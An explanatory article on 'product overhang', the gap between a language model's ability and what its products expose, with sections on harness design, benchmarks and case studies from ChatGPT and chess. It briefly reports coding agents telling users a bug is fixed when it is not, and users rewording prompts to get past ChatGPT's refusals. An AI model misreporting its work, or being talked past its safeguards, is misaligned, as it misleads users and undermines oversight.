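# Product overhang in language models: when a model can do more than its products let it

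## What is product overhang, and how would you recognise it?

Product overhang is the gap between what a language model can already do and what the products built on it let people do with it. Suppose a model can edit a whole software project, opening files, changing them and running the tests, but the only product on sale uses it to finish the line of code a programmer is typing. Programmers can't use the rest of the model's ability until someone builds a different product on it.

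Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "product overhang" to explain why he built the tool. To apply the term precisely, we need to distinguish several things that people usually call by a single name, such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT".

A language model continues a piece of text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Software called the harness does this for the model. The harness also writes the model's instructions, gives it tools, feeds back results and controls when it stops. A product combines the model, the harness and a user interface into what people use.

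The harness of a simple autocomplete tool sends the model the code around the cursor, requests a short continuation and displays it. A harness can also run the model in a loop with tools, and a model run this way is called an agent. The harness sends the user's request with a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. When the model's output names a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the output names no tool or the budget runs out.

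Several products can use the same model. In an interview for Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Cherny explained that people reach the same Claude through a desktop application, a website and the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. In the terminal, Claude can run commands and see every file in the current folder, which it cannot do on the website. The software that adds these abilities can be small. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) describes the tool as a lightweight layer on top of the model, whose most complex part is the system that asks the user's permission before an action.

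Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light training to bring out the most a model can do. Every claim about what a model "can do" depends on some elicitation. Nobody observes a model with no harness at all, since someone has to write even a bare request.

### Cherny's definition and its date

Cherny gave his fullest definition to the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026). He said there is an overhang when the model is "totally capable" of something but "no one has built the product that lets the model do it". He was recalling the autumn of 2024, when every coding product was a code editor or an extension to one, but he said he had the same feeling in 2026.

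But in the same answer he said that the model of the time, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, "was not very good yet" and that "fancy autocomplete" was the best it could do. If that were literally true, the autocomplete products of 2024 were already getting everything out of the model, and there was no overhang. His interview with Lightcone, the podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has the same tension. He said that the model seemed ready and nobody had built a product to harness it, but also that the tool could not really code at first and wrote perhaps a tenth of his own code when it launched in February 2025. He described Anthropic's policy as building for the model of six months from now.

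Building for a future model means betting that the weights will improve, whereas an overhang concerns weights that already exist. The two descriptions can both be right if they apply to different tasks. Cherny's prototype surprised him with things Sonnet 3.5 could do once it had a tool for running commands, but those did not include writing most of an engineer's code. Whether there was an overhang therefore depends on the task.

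Cherny was using the term "product overhang" by 11 February 2026, more than five months before Envisioning's glossary entry *product overhang* (31 July 2026) tied it to the launch of Anthropic's Opus 5 model. Posting as bcherny in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, he described a constant feeling that the model is "outpacing what any given product is able to offer", and added "product overhang" in brackets. He also spoke of an "insane feeling of product overhang" in the Lightcone interview, which Stellar Moments' *Inside Claude Code* (2026) dates to 17 February.

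The phrase may be older than either occasion. Cherny told Orosz the story of the prototype for the September 2025 article. Orosz's freely available account does not use the phrase, but Cherny may already have been using it in conversation. The phrase was coined by February 2026 at the latest.

### Three neighbouring ideas

The word "overhang" was familiar in writing about AI long before this. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed a "hardware overhang", meaning computing power that has accumulated before anyone has the software to use it. More recent writers have applied the word, or the idea behind it, to language models in ways that are easy to confuse with Cherny's.

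Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote and spoke in 2022 and 2023 of a "capability overhang", meaning that models have abilities nobody knows about because nobody has thought to test for them. In Cherny's case, somebody knows or strongly suspects that the model can do the task, but there is no product that lets it.

People can also underuse a model because they don't think to ask it to do a task, and Cherny gave Lightcone an example. He was hunting by hand for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program hold on to more and more memory. A colleague asked Claude Code to find it, and the agent wrote itself a small tool for analysing the program's memory and found the leak before Cherny did. Both engineers had the same product with the same model, so the product wasn't what held Cherny back. He had not thought to ask, which he blamed on his habit of judging the model by what it could do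 six months before. Envisioning counts such "under-asked" tasks as product overhang. By Cherny's own definition they fall outside it, and they need a different remedy, because a better product does little for someone who never tries the task.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models have great raw ability which simple obstacles keep them from using, and that removing the obstacles yields large gains. His list of remedies includes tools and better harnesses, which would count as closing a product overhang. It also includes further training, for example training on human ratings of the model's answers, and this changes the weights. A company that unhobbles a model in Aschenbrenner's sense may end up with a different model. (Hobbling in a narrower sense, a product's active restriction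 of something its model would otherwise do well, is one possible cause of product overhang.)

Finally, OpenAI has used "capability overhang" since 2026 for the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, firms and countries get from it. That gap can be wide even when the products are excellent. Cherny's own comparison with the tractor, in the Platformer interview, is mostly about this kind of gap: farmers needed training to use tractors, and for a long time horses were often cheaper. He also recalled that early tractors might work for wheat but not for corn, which is the only one of these obstacles that resembles a product overhang.

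### A formula

These distinctions become easier to hold on to in symbols. Let S(M, H, t) be the chance that model M, running in harness H, completes task t. Write B for the best known harness and P for the product that people can get. The product overhang on that task is then

O(t) = S(M, B, t) − S(M, P, t)

with the same weights in both terms, both harnesses taken from the same date, and a stated budget of time and money per task. If a model completes a task 60% of the time in the best known harness and 5% of the time in the product, the overhang is 55 percentage points. It cannot be negative, because a product that nothing beats is itself the best known harness. It is zero when the product already gets the most out of the model, and equally zero when the model fails in every harness anyone has tried.

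The budget is the condition that people most often leave out. Autocomplete has to respond in a fraction of a second to be useful. No harness could edit a whole project in that time, so the overhang in the opening example exists only with a larger budget, such as ten minutes per task. The budget should be one that a real user would accept, set as a ceiling for both sides of the comparison. A product that uses only a small fraction of that budget will then show up as having an overhang.

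The words "best known" also need a limit, because a harness whose instructions contained the answer would succeed every time with almost any model. The designer must therefore build the harness without seeing the tasks used to test it, and it should work for a whole class of tasks instead of one.

The word "known" also means that the formula can give zero when Cherny would say that an overhang exists, because until somebody builds a prototype, the best known harness may be no better than the products on sale. His "feeling" is better understood as a prediction that the formula will give a positive number once someone builds a prototype. For a period in late 2024, the evidence from such a prototype existed only inside Anthropic. By Orosz's account, half of the company's engineers were using Claude Code within five days of its internal release in November, when no outsider could get it.

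A researcher can also run an old model in a newer harness. The result is evidence of what the old model could have done, but anyone who reports it should say that it was measured in hindsight. Clark's idea can be stated in the same terms. Let U be the best harness that anyone could ever build. The difference S(M, U, t) − S(M, B, t) is ability that nobody has yet brought out, and adding it to the product overhang gives the full gap between the product and the model's potential on that task. Nobody can measure Clark's part directly, but better elicitation moves some of it into Cherny's part, the product overhang, where it can be measured.

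Insisting on a single date also prevents another confusion. Cherny told Lightcone that the software around a model might improve its performance by 10 or 20%, depending on the field, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. This offhand estimate seems to conflict with the idea of a large overhang, because it makes the harness a minor and temporary matter. But a harness can affect S in different ways. Better instructions may raise the success rate from 50% to 60% on a task the product already permits, and a stronger model may soon reach 60% without them. A chat product that cannot access a user's files, however, has a success rate of zero at repairing a program in those files unless the user pastes them in, and a better model would not change that. Cherny's estimate is compatible with a large overhang if the estimate concerns refinements and the overhang concerns access, though he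 does not make this distinction himself.

### The same-weights test

Following this formula, a tester would change only the product and see whether the task becomes possible. The tester would choose the tasks and the standard of success in advance, record the exact model version, and then run each task many times in both the existing product and the alternative harness, under the same budget. Each task needs many runs because a model's output varies from run to run. If a task succeeds in 1 of 20 runs in the old product and 12 of 20 in the new one, chance is a poor explanation, but a difference of 1 against 3 would be inconclusive.

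Many stories about product overhang fail this test because the model changed as well as the product. Envisioning reports Cherny's example of rewriting Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language into another. Opus 5 did it in 11 days from one prompt plus some steering, where earlier models would have needed months of human engineering. This compares different models, so better weights could account for all of the improvement.

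Extra training can be harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. Cherny says that he built his prototype on Sonnet 3.5, while Orosz writes that Cherny used "the Claude 3.6 model". Both may be right, because in October 2024 Anthropic released a second set of weights under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers nicknamed 3.6. Someone who compared an autocomplete tool running the original June weights with an agent running the October ones would think both used the same model, and would credit the agent's harness with any improvement that came from the new training.

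More computing can have a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and a new harness makes 18 independent attempts and keeps any that passes an automatic check. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The harness has raised the success rate twelvefold, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. This may be a good product if attempts cost little to run and the check is reliable, but comparing the two designs is fair only if the old product also gets 18 attempts.

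Human help is harder to hold constant, because the interface affects how much help users give. The Hacker News discussion began when Claude Code stopped listing the files the agent was reading and showed only how many there were. In the replies to Boris Cherny's comment, users explained why they wanted the names back. One had often noticed from the list that the agent lacked some context, and had interrupted to supply it. Another, a chief technology officer, wanted to see in the first few seconds whether the agent was looking in the right part of the code, and saw it go wrong about once a day. The agent's success rate therefore depended partly on these users. A screen-reader user objected that the choice was now between no information and far too much, so the same change to the display may have altered the success rate by different amounts for different people. A test should either forbid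 intervention or fix how much the user may intervene.

Demonstrations can also mislead because they are often picked examples. Someone who tries a task 30 times with a 5% chance of success each time has a 79% chance of seeing it work at least once, and can then show only the success. Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic's agent Cowork had booked him eight flights and five hotels in a couple of hours, with one mistake, a hotel at around $5,000 a night. He said that it usually works "okay" and that this time was special. He also gave it as an example of trying out a new model, so the story is about a better model in a familiar product, and it would tell us little about overhang even if it happened every time.

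### Dividing the credit

A model and its product usually improve together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Cherny's record is typical. In December 2025 he recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write commands without errors and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the 30 days before he wrote, he had contributed 259 sets of changes to his projects, and Claude Code had written every line using the model Opus 4.5. By then both the model and most of the product were new. Cherny told Lightcone in February 2026 that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old. He was therefore comparing the old model in the old product with the new model in the new product. To separate the two effects, someone would also have to measure the old model in the new product and the new model in the old product.

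Suppose a tester has all four pass rates, where a pass rate is the share of a set of tasks that a model completes correctly.

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 60% |
| New model | 8% | 75% |

The pass rate rises 70 points overall, from 5% to 75%. If the product is replaced first, the new product adds 55 points (from 5% to 60%) and the new model adds 15 (from 60% to 75%). If the model is replaced first, the new model adds only 3 points (from 5% to 8%) and the new product adds 67 (from 8% to 75%). The model's share is five times as large when the product is replaced first, even though the four measurements are the same.

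This is because 12 of the 70 points need both improvements. The new product alone adds 55 points and the new model alone adds 3. The remaining 12 appear only when the two are combined, so they are counted towards whichever change comes last. Averaging the two orders splits these 12 points equally, which gives the product (55 + 67) / 2 = 61 of the 70 points and the model (15 + 3) / 2 = 9. For two factors, this average is the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort.

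The average is a fair convention, and it makes the shares add up to the total. Without it, rival claims can easily add up to more. The product's builders could point out that removing their work would lose 67 points, and the people who trained the model could point out that removing theirs would lose 15. Both statements are true, but the two figures add up to 82 points when the total is only 70.

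If the new product is the best known harness, the old product's overhang is 55 points with the old model and 67 points with the new one, so the 61 points should not be mistaken for the overhang. Putting the new model into the old product increased the overhang by 12 points, although the pass rate that users saw rose by only 3 points. Cherny describes this situation when he says that the model keeps outpacing the product. Someone who watched only the product's pass rate would have taken the new model for a minor update.

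Filling in all four cells takes some planning ahead. Running the new model in the old product is easy if someone has kept the software. Running the old model in the new product requires the old weights, so outsiders can no longer do this once a company withdraws the model from sale.

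## How can a product hide something its model can do?

The same-weights test can show that a product holds its model back, but not where in the product this happens. When a user types "find and fix the bug in my project", the product determines how the model receives that request, which files come with it, which tools the model has, how long its answer may be, how many steps it may take, whether it can check its work, and which model gets the request. This list is close to the six duties of a harness in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026): observation, context, control, action, state and verification. A failure at any of these points usually gives the user a wrong fix or no fix, which is also what the user would see if the model couldn't do the task.

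### The wording of the request

A product sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before anything the user writes. These instructions might ask for the corrected code and nothing else. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can draw on everything already written. If the model has to start with the fix, it can't first write down what each function returns and use those notes to work out the fix. It may then give the user a wrong answer that looks tidy and confident.

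Kojima, Gu and colleagues measured this effect, mainly on arithmetic, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and left its weights unchanged. In the direct condition, the prompt ended with a phrase such as "The answer is", so the model had to answer at once. In the other condition, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" and the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then gave the model the question and its reasoning in a second call and asked for the final answer. With this method, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. Google's largest PaLM model also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

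The researchers also tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. Six that encouraged the model to work through the problem scored above 70%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%. Adding words alone therefore doesn't help. The best phrase's score may be slightly inflated by selection, since the researchers compared the phrases on the same problems, but five others did almost as well.

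The phrase did little for sums that need only one step, and it lowered accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%. Small models didn't benefit either. The apparent gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was mostly an artefact. Accuracy seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the direct score was already 54.3% when the prompt for the answer was just "The answer is". With the same change, accuracy on MultiArith still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%. So a product that allowed only immediate answers to problems like MultiArith's had an overhang of roughly 60 percentage points, provided its users could accept a longer answer and a second call to the model.

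Users now rarely need to ask a model to reason step by step. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models with public weights to give only a final answer. The models still answered at length on 43% of the GSM8K questions, and most of those long answers contained reasoning. They also tested a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, on 398 competition problems with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Asking for steps added only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone. But when they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, the gap was 16.0 points. Written reasoning still helps this model a good deal, but the model mostly supplies it unasked. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off.

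A system prompt can become outdated as models improve. For example, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that an old instruction to reason in steps may hinder a newer model.

Users can leave out information the model needs. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 88% of real requests to coding agents contain little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. Only 5% of the real requests state the behaviour the user wants from a bug fix or the reason for a new feature. A product could ask the user how the program should behave. If it doesn't, the agent may change something the user considers correct and appear to have misunderstood the code.

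### The files the model receives

In a simple chat product, the model receives only the code that the user pastes in. Other products search the project and send the model the files that best match the request. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used a design of this kind as a baseline. A search program picked the files whose words best matched a bug report, and the model had to write its repair from those files in a single answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo repaired 2.67% of 300 real bugs this way. The model also couldn't run anything or try again, so the search was only part of the problem. But a search like this can miss the right file, because a bug report describes a symptom and may share few words with the faulty code. The user then gets a plausible change in the wrong place.

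Sending more text can also cause problems, because a model can only take in a limited amount at one time, known as its context window. An agent's history grows with every file it reads. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could switch off the part that shortens this history. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no shortening, 79% of the runs overflowed the window and ended, and most runs stopped while the model was still looking for the fault. Cutting or summarising old material raised the success rate by an average of 36 points. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the same measures added only 2.7 points. To a user, an agent that overflows its window seems to read file after file and then give up before changing anything.

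### The tools

An agent that can reach the whole project still needs a way to act on it. Yang and colleagues tested whether a model would do better with commands designed for it than with the command line that programmers use. Their tasks came from SWE-bench, which collects real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A repair counts as successful if the project's tests pass. They tuned their commands on separate development examples, then ran the main comparison on 300 test tasks with a budget of $4 per task.

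SWE-agent's search commands returned at most 50 matches and, if there were more, an instruction to narrow the query. Its file viewer showed up to 100 numbered lines at a time. One editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and rejected changes that introduced syntax errors. The harness also reduced older output to a single line to keep it from filling the context window. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo. A "demonstration" is a worked example in the prompt.

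| Set-up | Bugs repaired | Average cost per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|
| Files picked by search, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Command line, no demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Command line, with demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% | not given |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The paper's summary attributes a gain of 10.7 points to the new interface, but that figure compares SWE-agent, given a demonstration, to the command line without one. The interface added 7 points when both setups had a demonstration and 9 when neither did. The weights were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a command line alone hid some of GPT-4 Turbo's ability.

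The researchers then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time. Without the editing command, the share of repaired bugs fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, because the model had to rewrite whole files or use awkward substitution commands that gave no feedback. Without the syntax check, it fell to 15.0%. Showing the entire file instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%, and showing only 30 lines lowered it to 14.3%. A search tool modelled on human code editors, which displayed one match at a time, did worse (12.0%) than no special search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. A three-point difference is only nine bugs, so the smaller effects would need repeated runs to confirm, but the effect of removing the editing command is much larger.

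Newer models need much less of this help. SWE-agent's developers later released *mini-swe-agent*, whose only tool is bash, a standard program for running typed commands. They write of their earlier special tools that "a lot of this is not needed at all". Mini-swe-agent scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, though this isn't comparable to the 18% from 2024 because both the models and the tasks differ. SWE-bench now uses mini-swe-agent to compare models.

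Fan and colleagues tested how well models manage with bash alone. The largest, Nemotron-3 550B, went from 65.8% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified when they took away its special file and search tools, at about half the cost. The smallest, Nemotron-3 30B, fell from 25.2% to 10.2% and kept calling tools that the harness no longer provided. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but gained almost 7 on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

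Purpose-built tools can hold a strong model back. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks in a simulated software company, from coding to office work. With only bash, the models scored 22 to 25 points higher than with only a fixed list of 60 purpose-built tools. The researchers wrote that list themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Giving the models both bash and the list brought no detectable improvement over bash alone. A user of a product with such a fixed list would see an agent that handles routine requests and fails on anything its designers didn't foresee.

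### The length of the answer and the number of steps

Developers usually limit how much a model may write. OpenAI says in its help pages that these limits control cost, speed up responses and keep them relevant. But when a model reasons before it answers, the hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer described a chat application that returned no text for a prompt that needed complex reasoning. Each failed response had used exactly 2,048 tokens, the default limit, a large part of them on reasoning. Someone who asked such an application to find a bug would get a blank reply, and might well conclude that the bug was too hard for the model.

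In an agent, the harness also determines what happens when an answer hits the limit. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined runs from several harnesses and found that one, PI, ended the run. Another, openJiuwen, prompted the model to continue from its partial reasoning. Of the 100 runs it resumed this way, 48 earned at least some credit.

Step limits keep an agent from spending money indefinitely. A limit does little harm if it mostly stops runs that would have failed anyway. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 93% of successful runs finished before the $4 budget ran out, compared with 69% of all runs, so the researchers doubted that a larger budget would help much. But the right limit depends on the model. GPT-4 Turbo's successful repairs took a median of 12 steps, whereas Nemotron-3 550B's runs in Fan and colleagues' tests took a median of over 70. A limit of 30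 steps would have let most of GPT-4 Turbo's successful repairs finish but cut off most of the Nemotron runs.

Some harnesses also stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. Li and colleagues found that the harness OpenHands ended 55 runs for this reason, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an editing command with a required part missing. In one task, Kimi worked out a complete design, sent the same faulty command four times and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. To an OpenHands user, Kimi would have seemed unable to write the program, though it had failed only to fill in the editing command correctly.

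### Checking the work

Programmers rarely get a repair right without running it. If a product can't run code, the user has to run it and paste the error message back, and a user who doesn't is left with the model's first attempt. Li and colleagues examined 192 cases in which an agent received a sign of failure that it could act on. The agents most often responded by diagnosing or patching the problem, which worked 116 times out of 133. The sample is small and comes from selected pairs of runs, but it suggests that models can repair many of their mistakes if the harness reports them.

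Sometimes the agent never reports back. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and in 34 runs the final command never finished, so the user would see a frozen agent. Being able to run checks isn't always enough. Many of the remaining failures Li and colleagues found came at the end, when an agent took its own test as proof that it had finished. In those cases the agent tells the user that the bug is fixed, and the user later finds out that it isn't.

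### The default model

A product can also send the request to a weaker model than the user expects. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends gpt-6.2-astra for most work that needs reasoning, and gpt-6-luna for the lowest cost and delay. A company may have good reasons to choose the cheaper model for its coding assistant, but its users may know only the product's name. Even a product that lets users choose a model, such as ChatGPT, has to set one as the default.

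When a product uses a cheaper model, its weights differ from those of the company's best model, so a failure to fix a bug isn't an overhang of the cheaper model. That model may really be unable to fix the bug, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the best model can't either. Many products also set a default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Lowering that setting leaves the weights unchanged, so any ability it hides does count as product overhang.

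### Oversights and chosen limits

Some of these limits come from mistakes, such as not setting a time limit on commands. Others are deliberate trade-offs for cost, speed, safety or ease of use. An engineer can usually fix a mistake without making anyone worse off, but removing a deliberate limit brings back the problem it was meant to prevent.

Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 show how hard it is to tell a product problem from a model problem from the outside. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a series of complaints to these changes. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which rules out a change in the weights.

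A default setting can keep most users from getting a model's best results, even when they are free to change it. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning made the product appear frozen and used up customers' allowances. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling them they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

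The change of 26 March introduced a bug. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, so that resuming it would cost less. Instead, the product kept clearing it at every later turn, and Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier changes. To users, the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

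On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. It wanted to make a verbose new model more concise, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic had chosen the limit deliberately but had not intended its effect on coding. A developer can therefore properly defend such a limit only after measuring how it affects the model's performance.

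Limits chosen for ease of use are harder to judge by test scores. The analyst Benedict Evans argued in his 2024 essay *Building AI products* that people can't see from a general chatbot what they can usefully ask it. A narrower product, with buttons and forms for one kind of work, can show them. It will refuse or ignore many requests that the model could handle, yet its users may get more done than with an empty text box.

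Permission prompts are a limit chosen for safety. The harness that Fan and colleagues built sorts each action into "allow", "ask" or "deny". In a product with such a system, the agent waits for the user's approval on every "ask" action, so a ten-minute repair can take all afternoon if the user is in a meeting. With a budget of ten minutes, the formula would count this as product overhang. But a command line that can run a project's tests can also delete the project, and many users would accept the delay to avoid that.

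One alternative is to run the agent in an isolated environment, where a bad command can do little damage. Mak and colleagues recommend bash alone where such isolation is possible, and a fixed list of approved tools where security or compliance rules require one. To measure how much the safer option lowers scores, they tested a version in which the model writes small programs that can call only the approved tools. In the simulated company, Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% with the approved tools and 69.4% with bash, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% and 67.1%.

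## What did chat interfaces hide, from GPT-3 to GPT-5?

In nearly all the best-known stories about abilities that chat interfaces hid, the model's weights changed along with the interface, so few of these stories pass the same-weights test as they stand.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send text to a model and receive a continuation. GPT-3 had not been specially trained to answer people. Given only a question, it might answer, or it might write five more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper. Developers therefore wrote prompts that made the answer they wanted the most likely continuation, often by placing a few solved examples before the real request.

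InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, did not need such careful prompting. OpenAI had asked people which of the model's responses they preferred and used their judgements to adjust its weights, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers could now give the model a plain instruction, such as "summarise this letter". Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic tests on a 2022 OpenAI model showed that the wording still mattered a great deal. OpenAI did not market any of these models to the general public.

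OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". According to an account quoted in Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. By one estimate, it had 100 million users in January 2023 (Heaven, 2023).

People who built ChatGPT told MIT Technology Review that little of its technology was new (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that "the same basic models" had been available on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that ChatGPT and its predecessors performed similarly on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Both remarks support the idea that a good interface let people use an ability the models already had.

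The third, the scientist Liam Fedus, described a change in the weights. The team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, but added conversational data and adjusted the training. That data turned out to have "a big positive impact". Leike also said the extra training was meant to teach the model, for example, to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear.

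ChatGPT therefore fails the same-weights test. Passing would have required running InstructGPT behind ChatGPT's web page and giving both models the same requests. Any developer with API access could easily have written the chat software in early 2022. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the software stores the conversation and sends all of it again with each new message. But Fedus recalled "so many prior attempts at a general-purpose chatbot" that he thought the odds were against this one. A chat window around a weaker model had evidently not been enough to make those attempts succeed.

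How much credit the interface deserves depends on the task. Schulman's remark about benchmarks suggests that InstructGPT would have done about as well on clear, self-contained requests, such as translating a paragraph. For about ten months, most people had no product that let them make such requests, and that gap was product overhang. The training probably mattered much more for requests that start out vague and become clear over several messages. Even then it needed the chat window, because a good follow-up question is of little use if the user can't answer it. In the four-cell table of models and products, much of the gain probably came from combining the two, and the interview gives no figures for dividing it.

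The number of users can't settle the matter either, because it also depends on price, publicity and curiosity. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after ChatGPT's launch, and Leike said of its popularity, "we don't understand".

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had also learned from people's preferences to refuse "a lot of requests", but that it was easy to write prompts that got round this. When a refused request succeeds after rewording, with the same weights, the formula gives a positive overhang. OpenAI wanted to keep this overhang and was adding successful workarounds to its training data so that the model would learn to ignore them.

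### The chess players

Chess is a sharper comparison, because every move is either legal or illegal and every game has a result. In 2023 OpenAI still sold one model that simply continued text, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, alongside its chat models. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini got it to play by formatting the prompt as a recorded game. The record named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800, and ended with the moves so far. The model continued the text with the next move. Carlini then added the reply to the record and prompted the model again.

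The model had certainly seen many common openings in training, so a sensible first move is little evidence of skill. But Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions that had never appeared online, and the model "still plays remarkably well". A commentator on *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* recalled reports from that year of a rating of about 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player.

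In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest difficulty. Most played terribly, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then an old model and a poor choice for other hard tasks, played well. The chat format seemed to be hiding a skill that the newer models must also have.

The models' weights also differ, though, and Dynomight lists several possible explanations for the gap in chess skill. Training a model to follow instructions might destroy the skill, OpenAI might have trained the older model on more chess games, some detail of the models' architecture might matter, or different kinds of training data might compete with one another. If the training destroyed the skill, or the model never saw enough games to learn it, changing the interface would not bring it out. Dynomight also found no comparable gap between the text-completion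 and chat versions of other companies' models, which counts against the idea that chat training always ruins chess skill.

Dynomight then ran a better experiment, which Willison (2024) summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. This one used GPT-4o throughout and varied only the prompt. The two changes that helped most were including a few examples of a position and a good reply, and having the model repeat every move of the game before giving its next one. With extensive work on the prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

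Having the model copy out the game first probably works because its next move then continues a game record, the form in which chess appeared in its training data. Without the repetition, the model has to give its move as a reply in a conversation, because the chat harness puts markers around the user's text to separate the speakers.

This second experiment passes the same-weights test, though Dynomight picked the best of many prompts, and copying out the game uses more tokens per move. Even so, the result shows that a plain chat request hid a good part of GPT-4o's skill. We can't infer from it how well GPT-4o would have played as a pure text-completion model, because OpenAI did not sell it in that form.

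Whether the product or the user was at fault is also debatable. ChatGPT users could have typed Dynomight's instructions themselves, but few would have thought of them. A product made for chess could have added them to every request without the user knowing.

Chat models were still poor at chess in the summer of 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of benchmark results written by Claude, reports that the leading models of July played at novice level and sometimes made illegal moves. It attributes this to their failure to keep track of the board. OpenAI's GPT-6 models came out after these tests. In 2023, Carlini had been amazed that a much older model seemed to keep track of the board so well. Models have become far more capable in general since then, but evidently not better at chess, so the old model's success is poor evidence of what a newer one could do behind a different interface.

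*ChessBench* also found that changing the harness to give Claude Opus a list of the legal moves in each position raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The model was still far from able to play chess, since even a legal move can be terrible, and if each move has a 73% chance of being legal, the chance of ten legal moves in a row is 0.73^10, or about 4%.

The list of moves also does part of the task for the model. If that is allowed, a tester could go further and let the model run the chess program Stockfish, and it would then beat nearly any human. The formula would give an enormous overhang, but the skill would be Stockfish's. The tester should allow Stockfish if the only goal is to win games, but forbid it if the goal is to find out what the model has learned about chess.

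### The model menu

By 2025 ChatGPT's users could choose from a menu of models whose names meant little to most people. The models that GPT-5 replaced in August included 4o, 4.1, 4.5, 4.1-mini, o4-mini, o4-mini-high, o3 and o3-Pro (Willison, 2025). Those whose names began with "o" were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They did better on hard questions, but the default was GPT-4o.

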